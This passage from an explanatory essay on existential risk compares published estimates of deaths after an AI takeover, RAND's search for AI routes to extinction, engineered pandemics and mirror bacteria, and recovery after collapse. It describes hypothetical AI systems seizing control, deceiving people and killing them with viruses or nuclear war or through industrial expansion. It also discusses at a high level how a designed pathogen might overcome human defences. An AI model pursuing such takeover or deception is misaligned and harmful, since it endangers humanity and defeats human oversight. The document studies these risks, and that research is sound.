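| Cause, given a takeover | Many people die | Extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
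| Takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active motives | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%. Treating them as independent gives 22%, because some worlds would have more than one sufficient cause, so 25% is a slightly generous rounding. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die:

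0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he reached the 35%, but his figures for separate causes roughly reproduce it. Among worlds where humanity survives, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people and the takeover itself about 21%. The total is about 36% after adding a few per cent for active motives and correcting for overlap between the causes.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to 25%. If the 25% also refers to expansion alone, as it seems to, his total for extinction rises to about 32%.

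### Why sparing people would be cheap

The 85% rests on the argument that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of an AI system's resources. A system that controlled everything could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume growing. Greenblatt expects this to delay its expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so a delay would lose some resources, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the systems will eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

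The philosopher William MacAskill made the same case in comments on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He estimated that present civilisation uses one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. On this argument, humanity would survive if even a few of the AI systems cared a tiny amount about preserving it. They might do so out of nostalgia, to study people, or to keep promises they had made to win human allies.

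An AI system might make this small sacrifice for two broad reasons. One is that it cares slightly about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might make an AI system care about people about as much as people would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't allow to die out.

The other reason is trade. Greenblatt has in mind trade with aliens the AI might meet, since the humans on Earth would have little to offer. He also includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's reasoning. A related idea is that if powerful beings elsewhere simulate takeovers and reward the AIs that spare people, an AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has some reason to spare them. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned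 AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AI systems intrinsically care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He gives a 75% chance that trade would give them the incentive to do so, if they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Those conditions are demanding, and nobody has evidence about what distant aliens would want in trade.

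### Would slight concern buy anything?

A billionth of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach is four galaxies, and one commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that even one galaxy, with its hundred billion stars, is enormously useful to a system with other plans for it. On this view, a weak preference for sparing people would normally have no effect, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of the money on apples. A system would need some further quality, such as a taste for variety, before it spared anyone.

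Greenblatt replied that he did not mean a weak preference. Some people will give a small share of their wealth to a cause however rich they become, and even people who try hard to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter answered that this describes humans well but poorly describes AI systems trained by trial and error to reach goals. No superintelligence exists to test either view. Greenblatt's distinction is coherent, but it makes the 85% harder to defend because the AI must have the right kind of concern as well as a small amount of it.

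Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about this danger for two decades, uses a similar analogy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. He can afford to give that to any particular stranger, but that doesn't mean he will. A superintelligence might likewise take Earth's sunlight even if it could easily do without it. Trade wouldn't protect humans either, because a superintelligence could probably use that sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than people could.

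Yudkowsky's analogy works against the people he was answering, who think that a superintelligence will leave Earth alone simply because space is big. It has less force against Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that an AI's small preference for preserving humans would act alongside its other preferences. People who want to conserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, and might keep a version that present humans would find horrible. Greenblatt's definition would count many such changes as deaths, so this objection is a direct challenge to his numbers.

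Trade has a similar problem, because the highest bidder might want frozen copies of people, or a zoo. A commenter argued that stored copies would appeal to more kinds of buyer than a living population would, so an AI hoping to sell would have reason to scan people and keep the files. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans nearly as bad as killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard a sale to aliens as the most plausible way for anyone to survive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they imagine aliens buying records of Earth and running digital copies of its people, and those copies debating whether everyone had technically died.

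Competition between AI systems could stop them from sparing humanity even if they had the right kind of concern for it. A single AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by delaying for a month. If several systems are racing for the same territory, one that stops to build shelters for humans may lose a large part of its share to a rival that doesn't stop. Together they could spare humanity by giving up a billionth of the total, but any system that tried this alone could lose far more, so they would need an agreement that each could trust. Greenblatt lists competition among the reasons a small motive to spare humans might fail, along with impatience and neglect, since large organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities.

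These disagreements change the estimate considerably. Another reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted their structure but put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly, for any reason, at no more than 10% to 15%. If that figure replaces Greenblatt's 85% and his adjustment for motives that fail stays the same, people are unprotected from industrial expansion in roughly 90% of takeovers. If expansion never killed anyone, his figures for the other two causes would still leave about a 9% chance of extinction. Most of the difference between the optimists and the pessimists therefore comes from how they judge the motives of future AI systems.

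### Killing people in order to win

Shelters that take few resources to build would not help people who die before the AI has won. An AI's slight concern for humans wouldn't protect them either, because a system only a little stronger than humanity has much more at stake than a month's delay. People might fire missiles at its computers or build a rival AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without human workers, it could remove those threats by releasing an engineered virus. One commenter considered this by far the most plausible route to extinction.

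Greenblatt's reply compares an AI takeover to a coup. Coups often kill few people because bloodshed provokes resistance. Critics of that comparison note that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI with robots may need neither subjects nor trading partners. But an AI that is steadily gaining power may have little to gain from a massacre, because killing millions early would alert everyone else, and by the time it could kill safely it might have no need to. Further deaths might also add little, since killing 30% of humanity might disrupt organised resistance almost as well as killing 90%.

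Nuclear war is another possible method, since an AI might start one by hacking or by faking orders. Greenblatt thinks a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion people killed directly. A takeover through nuclear war could therefore be among the deadliest events in history without coming close to extinction.

The more AI systems escape human control in different circumstances, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass killing, even if most wouldn't.

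### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John-Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much more lopsided forecast. He doubts that billions would die of industrial side effects while the rest survived. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also compares society to a patient whose body compensates for an illness until it suddenly can't. Armies, hospitals and power grids would limit deaths at first, but the toll would jump once they failed.

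Levin also compares a takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but no more. He thinks a similarly narrow range of capabilities and aims would lead an AI to kill only half of humanity. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh shelters against galaxies, since present systems that defy people often seem confused or openly malicious.

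Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He puts expected deaths given a takeover at 89%. That result follows if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the middle group loses about half its people:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

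On this reading, Levin assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people, although a takeover as Greenblatt defines it could kill nobody. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the share of people Levin expects a takeover to kill would fall to about 70%. He and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly about which futures count as takeovers.

Linch, a commenter replying to MacAskill, also found a death rate near 35% implausible and expected it to be either under 5% or over 95%. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average, which could result from nearly everyone dying in about a third of cases and hardly anyone dying in the rest.

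### From a 10% chance of takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares say they "mostly expect" superintelligence to kill everyone, "but only mostly", and give no percentage for what follows a takeover. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. If that extinction comes through a takeover, the implied probability of extinction given a takeover is at least as high, since the chance of a takeover can't exceed 100%.

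MacAskill puts the chance that the human species continues past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity at more than 50%, and maybe 80% or more. The species could continue after losing billions of people, so his estimate doesn't measure how many would die. It also covers more than violent takeover, since he expects people to feel fairly content in most cases of disempowerment.

The table applies each view to the same assumed 10% chance of takeover and a population of 8 billion.

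| View | Extinction given takeover | Resulting chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less | Under 5%, perhaps 2% or less | No figure |
| Greenblatt (2025) | 25% | 2.5% | 400 million |
| Levin | Up to 78% | Up to 7.8% | About 710 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | At least 90% | At least 9% | At least 720 million |

Levin's 78% is 29 divided by 37, and it is an upper limit because the 29% includes the zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumed 10% as far too low.

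Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements of this kind shouldn't change what people do, because even a takeover that spares everyone would disempower humanity. But these disagreements can change how risks rank by deaths. An engineered pandemic with the same 10% chance as takeover would have to kill an average of half of humanity to match takeover's expected deaths on Greenblatt's figures, and 89% on Levin's.

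For extinction, whether AI takeover ranks above engineered pathogens depends on how likely takeover is, how deadly it would be, and which pathogen estimate is used. The tournament's highest forecast for pathogens is the biorisk experts' 1%. Takeover's extinction risk exceeds that if the chance of takeover is above about 1.1% under Yudkowsky and Soares's view of its deadliness, 4% under Greenblatt's, or 5% under MacAskill's more optimistic 20%. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 2% would therefore have to decide how deadly it would be before ranking the two. Against the superforecasters' 0.01% for pathogens, takeover ranks higher even under MacAskill's figure if its chance is above 0.05%.

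## Whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone

The tournament's superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed mainly about whether an engineered disease could kill the last survivors. A disease could kill billions of people and still leave millions alive, so the chance of extinction depends on what would protect those millions and whether anything could overcome that protection.

### Why some people would probably survive

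To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, in every environment where people live, before they learned how to stop it. *Extinction of the human species* adds that any survivors would have to be unable to support themselves or have children.

Some people might avoid infection because they live in places that outsiders rarely visit. Others would recover, because immune systems vary and rare genetic traits can protect a few people even against very lethal diseases. People also change their behaviour as deaths mount. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2023), cites an estimate that simple measures other than drugs and vaccines may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A disease that killed most of its victims would frighten people far more than COVID-19 did. Evolution may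 also limit deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that deadlier pathogens often spread less well, which works against the most lethal natural strains.

These protections save different people, so their effects add up. Suppose 0.1% of the world's 8 billion people never catch a disease, and 0.01% of the rest catch it and recover. About 8 million people would escape infection and about 800,000 would recover. If the disease were completely lethal, the 800,000 would die, but the 8 million would still be alive. For the number of survivors to fall below the tournament's limit of 5,000, both protections would have to fail almost completely, each saving fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

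Past pandemics support this reasoning up to a point. Ord, whom Thorstad quotes, writes that losing 25% to 50% of the people in a region to the Black Death did not bring down civilisation across Europe. Losses in the Americas after 1492 were far worse. The Cambridge review cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie give losses of 86% for the Massachusett, 95% for the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% for the Western Abenaki. If a pandemic killed 98% of people worldwide, 160 million would survive.

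Historical evidence is limited because nobody would have been left to record a human extinction. Other species provide a partial check. Disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to the Cambridge review, but Thorstad finds only one confirmed case among mammals, a rat that lived on a single remote island. Ord argues that humans and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to exceed 0.1% per century, but that limit doesn't cover engineered pandemics.

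### What design could change

Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the worst properties a disease can have already occur separately in nature. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others reach almost every community on Earth. No known disease combines all the worst properties, and natural selection does little to favor one that would, but a person might try to design one.

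Deliberate design could weaken each of these protections. Immune variation would save fewer people if an attacker released several diseases, since someone who resists one may not resist another. The worst population collapses in the Americas happened when several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity. Changes in behaviour help only after people know about the danger, and a disease with a long incubation period could spread widely before anyone fell ill. It could also reach some remote places before they closed their borders. Isolation still seems the hardest protection to overcome, because even a very lethal disease can't infect people it never reaches.

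*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines how to defend people against such diseases. It considers an outbreak that spreads too fast for countermeasures, one that infects much of the population before symptoms appear, and one whose pathogen persists in the environment. It concludes that physical defences against all three are plausible. Its examples include masks and air cleaners for essential workers, routine genetic testing of wastewater at ten major airports, and shelters with filtered air.

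Patel and colleagues assumed that officials would act quickly and that most of the public would comply, which is optimistic after COVID-19. But preventing extinction requires much less than protecting a whole country. If shelters kept even 100,000 people alive until a vaccine arrived, humanity would survive a disease that killed everyone else.

Few attackers would want to kill everyone. The group usually cited as an exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax and killed people with nerve gas, but writers disagree about its aims. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe it as seeking extinction. The Cambridge review says it meant to spare its own several thousand members, and Thorstad denies that it sought the destruction of humanity. An attacker who hopes to survive has a reason to keep at least some people safe.

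### Mirror life

A mirror bacterium, which is still hypothetical, could weaken all of these protections at once. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and known life relies almost entirely on left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that existing life could not evolve into mirror life and that nobody has reported making any, but that a laboratory might one day create a mirror bacterium.

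Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control it. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work. Scientists could probably develop new treatments for people, but protecting every affected species and environment would likely be impossible.

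An ordinary epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that mirror bacteria could instead live and spread in the environment, and would be nearly impossible to remove. Isolated people might avoid infection for years and still be exposed eventually. Differences between people's immune systems would matter less, because all immune systems depend on the same molecular handedness. Crops and farm animals might also fall ill, so a community that stayed uninfected could still go hungry.

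All this is inference about an organism that doesn't exist. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to grow slowly at first, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, and they acknowledge that some immune defences would still work. Sweere works for a fund set up to examine the risks of mirror life. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that antibodies can recognise some mirror molecules, so mammals would have some defence. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already live undetected on Earth, in which case nature may be able to cope with them, though they know of no evidence that such microbes exist. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a forum essay, stresses that the scientists' main report concerns one specific kind of bacterium, and that mirror viruses are very unlikely to be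 a threat.

Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, publicly warned about mirror life in December 2024 and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. By 2026, most scientists writing about the subject agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that the risks far outweigh the benefits, and *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees". Some US funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, ECOticias reports.

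Governments have done less. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts estimate a few decades. AI that speeds up laboratory research could shorten that time. Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to come first, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds.

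Mirror life is therefore an exception to the rule that people can usually repair the damage from an accident. A single escape from a laboratory might be permanent, even if no one intended harm.

### Is Ord's 3% too high?

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had earlier used three methods to estimate the risk of extinction, and two of them gave far lower figures.

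| Estimate | Basis | Chance over about a century |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Personal judgement | 3.3% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, model 1 | Survey of conference participants in 2008 | 2% |
| Model 2 | Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Model 3, terrorism | Power law for attacks | 0.014% |
| Model 3, war | Power law for wars | 0.005% |

The second model starts from a risk assessment of research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie scaled its estimate up to the whole world, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that such research starts a pandemic. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would become an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative.

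Their third model extends the power law discussed earlier to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, it gives

0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year,

or 0.014% per century. The 0.1 is their assumption that a tenth of attacks this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down.

Ord's estimate is about 240 times the figure for terrorism. He includes unrecoverable collapse, but that can't explain most of the gap, since the second model includes it too and gives an even lower number.

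Thorstad mainly objects that Ord never argues for his 1 in 30 estimate. In his reading, Ord describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme, cheaper biotechnology and people who might want mass death, but none of these shows that anyone could make a disease capable of ending humanity. Laboratories have let pathogens escape, but even a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would not come close to causing extinction. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, yet an expert Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

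Thorstad is right about the missing argument. However, he also relies on a consensus of sceptical experts, and a reader who checked one of his earlier posts found that it cited two papers, with seven authors in total, and a four-person panel. Another reader pointed out that Ord's estimate extends far into the future, so the limits of amateur biology in 2023 are weak evidence of what amateurs could do in 2085.

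Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower figures do not refute Ord's estimate either. Their 10% and 1 in 10,000 are guesses about the step in dispute, from a terrible pandemic to one that kills everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also acknowledge that models based on historical data miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. Ord's 3% could be correct, but the evidence he gives fits 0.3% or 0.03% just as well.

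### How much AI adds

Recent forecasts of AI's effect concern much smaller epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test. If these yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

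Both groups expected AI to reach these levels no earlier than 2030, but further research by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio indicates that it had already reached some of them. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would together bring the risk back almost to 0.3%.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills one person in 80,000 worldwide. AI could make epidemics of this size five times as likely without making extinction five times as likely, especially if it mostly helps unskilled attackers make ordinary weapons. It could also make extinction more than five times as likely if it gave experts abilities that nobody has now. A fivefold increase in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate would bring it to only 0.07% per century. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*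 notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, a separate RAND team studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would have that goal. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

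The RAND team found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all usable farmland. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of far stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it. Anyone attempting it would have to hide a huge manufacturing effort from international monitors.

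The finding on pathogens is less definite. Vermeer's article describes a pandemic as a plausible extinction threat, while the report, as quoted by The Sociable, could neither establish that extinction was likely nor rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is again isolation, because communities would cut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

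The RAND team therefore concluded that extinction would take a sustained effort. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. The last two requirements are hard for any attacker to meet. A terrorist group that released a disease would probably be too busy surviving to hunt for isolated villages.

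The claim that an AI would have to intend extinction to cause it is less well supported. RAND's three routes didn't include Greenblatt's case, in which industrial expansion after a takeover could kill everyone as a by-product.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about human extinction, replied that the study had the order of events wrong. It argued that an AI could first take control with relatively few deaths, and then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time. People who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

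The Dutch comparison is loose, since the Germans were also winning on the ground and had a conventional army to occupy the country. But the Nazis murdered most of the country's Jews after the surrender, when their victims had little chance of resisting or escaping. The general point also holds for RAND's list of requirements. An AI that controlled the world's governments and industry would already have the physical systems it needed and would have much less reason to deceive anyone. It could spend decades building robots to maintain its power supply. The only remaining requirement would be a motive to kill, which the RAND study did not assess.

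## Whether civilisation would recover after mass death

If some people survive an engineered pandemic, whether the loss is permanent depends on what their descendants can rebuild. Population, industry, free institutions and good long-run prospects could each return without the others. For example, a world of 3 billion peasants under one tyrant would have recovered much of its population but little of its industry, freedom or long-run prospects.

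Estimates of recovery also start from different depths of collapse. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. This has happened to many past empires. Ord means a world with no civilisation anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. In an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), he says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others put it at 10%.

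### Population

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, estimates that at least 100 to 1,000 people would be needed for enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth. For example, today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of some genetic diseases.

Famine, drought and further disease are bigger threats to small groups than inbreeding. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. With more survivors than that, extinction would require many separate groups to fail at about the same time. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

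0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the fate of one group doesn't affect the others or share a cause with theirs. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared causes, such as cooling after a nuclear war, would make extinction more likely than the calculation implies.

The disease may also not cause most of the deaths. Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but damages no buildings or farmland. She expects food, water and power systems to keep working in at least some places. If they failed everywhere, stored supplies would last the 4 billion survivors at most a year, and she expects fighting over them to leave 10 million to 100 million people alive.

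Numbers could then grow back fairly quickly. If 99% of humanity died, 80 million people would be left. Growing at 1% a year, they would pass 8 billion after

ln(100) / ln(1.01) ≈ 463 years.

Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that 1% annual population growth is typical of farming societies, but the historical average is much lower. According to A Happier World's video summary of the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the world last had 80 million people in about 2500 BC. It reached 1 billion in about 1800, so the average growth rate was about 0.06% a year. The forecast on Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) is that the population would take 1,300 years to get back to 1 billion, which implies growth of about 0.18% a year.

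| Yearly growth | Basis | Years from 80 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | World peak in the 1960s | 212 |
| 1% | Rodriguez's rate for farming societies | 463 |
| 0.18% | Implied by the Metaculus forecast | About 2,600 |
| 0.06% | Average from 2500 BC to 1800 | About 7,800 |

Survivors would probably do better than the historical average, because they would know about germs. Handwashing, latrines, clean water, and sugar and salt solutions for diarrhoea save many lives and need almost no technology. But people would also have to want large families. Spears, Vyas and colleagues note that existing projections give no estimate of how likely fertility is to rise back to replacement level from its present decline. Rodriguez cites an estimate that even advanced subsistence farming could feed only about 3 billion people, so a return to 8 billion would also require industry.

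Metaculus has also asked about a 95% fall, which would leave fewer than 400 million people. In Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling*, the forecast for extinction was once 30%, with a spread from 6.5% to 60%, and was later 22%. If extinction doesn't follow, Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gives a 60.6% chance of recovery to that level. Together, the later extinction forecast and this one imply a 47% chance that humanity both survives and regains 5 billion by the year 3000:

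0.78 × 0.606 ≈ 0.47

This is much more pessimistic than Rodriguez, who thinks extinction is very unlikely even after a nuclear war that kills 90% of people. The cause of the disaster may explain the difference. The questions don't specify a cause, but in Metaculus's 2023 forecasts AI accounted for about 96% of the combined near-extinction risk from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Forecasters who answered consistently would therefore have been thinking mostly about survivors of an AI catastrophe. The 47% is probably too low for a plague, and it is a rough estimate for any cause because only 31 people answered the recovery question.

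### Industry

Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate allows 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to industrialise. The 2,500-year figure comes from a study of 23 regions, and the other two are rougher. All three assume favourable conditions. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the environment is intact, but is unsure about recovery beyond that.

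Survivors of a plague would start with large advantages, some of which Rodriguez lists in a second essay that she describes as a rough draft from 2019 and 2020. They could melt scrap metal instead of mining ore, copy existing engines and take generators out of cars. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and books in dry climates can last for centuries.

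Having an example to copy isn't always enough to recover a lost skill. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures after the fall of Rome and didn't recover it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations also lose skills because few pupils surpass their teachers. Rodriguez replies that the Romans left no libraries like ours, and expects the knowledge most useful for survival to be fairly easy to learn from books. Much of medicine and laboratory science depends on practice that no book conveys, so those fields would return more slowly.

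Fuel is a common worry, because industrial societies have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. A Happier World warns that 80 million people would struggle to industrialise without accessible coal, and cites this as a reason to close coal plants now. For a collapse in the near future, the problem seems manageable. Rodriguez notes that a single American surface mine produced 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that oil would be hard to get but plenty of coal remains near the surface. Charcoal could replace some coal, as it does in parts of Brazil's steel industry. Forests would soon grow back over abandoned farms, but people would need that land for food again as the population grew.

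Climate could be a more lasting obstacle. People in several separate regions began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after the last glacial period ended and temperatures became stable. This suggests that people readily take up farming when the climate is suitable and rarely do otherwise. Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since writing the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. A plague wouldn't cause that warming, but its survivors would still face any warming that had already happened.

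We also don't know how much the first industrial revolution depended on luck. Ord notes that civilisation arose independently more than five times, but industry began only once, in Britain. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. We can infer little about luck from this single case, because ideas travelled so widely by then that other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialise independently.

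Rodriguez's best guess is that industry would return within 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000. She compares these periods with the rate of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At that rate, the risk of extinction over 33,000 years is only about 4%, so she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. A much weaker bound on the extinction rate, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, gives a chance of 32% to 99%. She assumes in both calculations that survivors will eventually rebuild industry unless something natural kills them first, which excludes permanent stagnation and all human-made dangers.

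### Institutions

Ord finds it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a forum essay from 2020, agrees about the technology but doubts that the institutions would survive. Trade would stop, perhaps a billion desperate people might try to enter the country, and panicking foreign governments might attack it. Even if the government survived, it might not stay democratic.

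At 1% growth a year, the population would take about 18 generations to recover from a 99% loss. The survivors' descendants would know elections and courts only from stories and books. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks that extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse are both unlikely. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he argues that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

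A rebuilt society's values might also be better. If industrial growth tends to produce democracy and the abolition of slavery, both would probably return along with industry. If they were historical accidents, a rebuilt society could end up with almost any values. Most farming states in history were autocratic and many kept slaves, so a world that started again from farming would probably be less free than today's democracies for a long time, though it is much less certain that it would stay that way. David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after a catastrophe, suggests that the disaster itself might also favour survivors who are nastier or less trusting.

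Rodriguez is more hopeful, because laws, religions and political customs often outlast buildings and tools. She guesses that surviving institutions and values would make industry return 5 to 10 times faster. She calls this guess very speculative, but it is by far the largest factor in her overall estimate that recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialisation. Without it, the other factors multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so recovery could take longer than the first industrialisation did.

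### Long-run prospects

Survivors of one disaster may be badly prepared for another. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, argue that survivors may live in small communities that are cut off from trade and must feed themselves and rebuild alone. If a volcanic eruption then filled the air with dust and ruined harvests, no one could send them food. Maher and Baum suggest stockpiling food where people are likely to survive, such as the highlands near the equator, and building libraries designed to outlast a catastrophe.

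For this reason, Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe if it lasts forever or if it leaves humanity more likely to go extinct than to rebuild. Rodriguez's first essay deliberately excludes second disasters, so its reassuring figures don't rule out the latter outcome.

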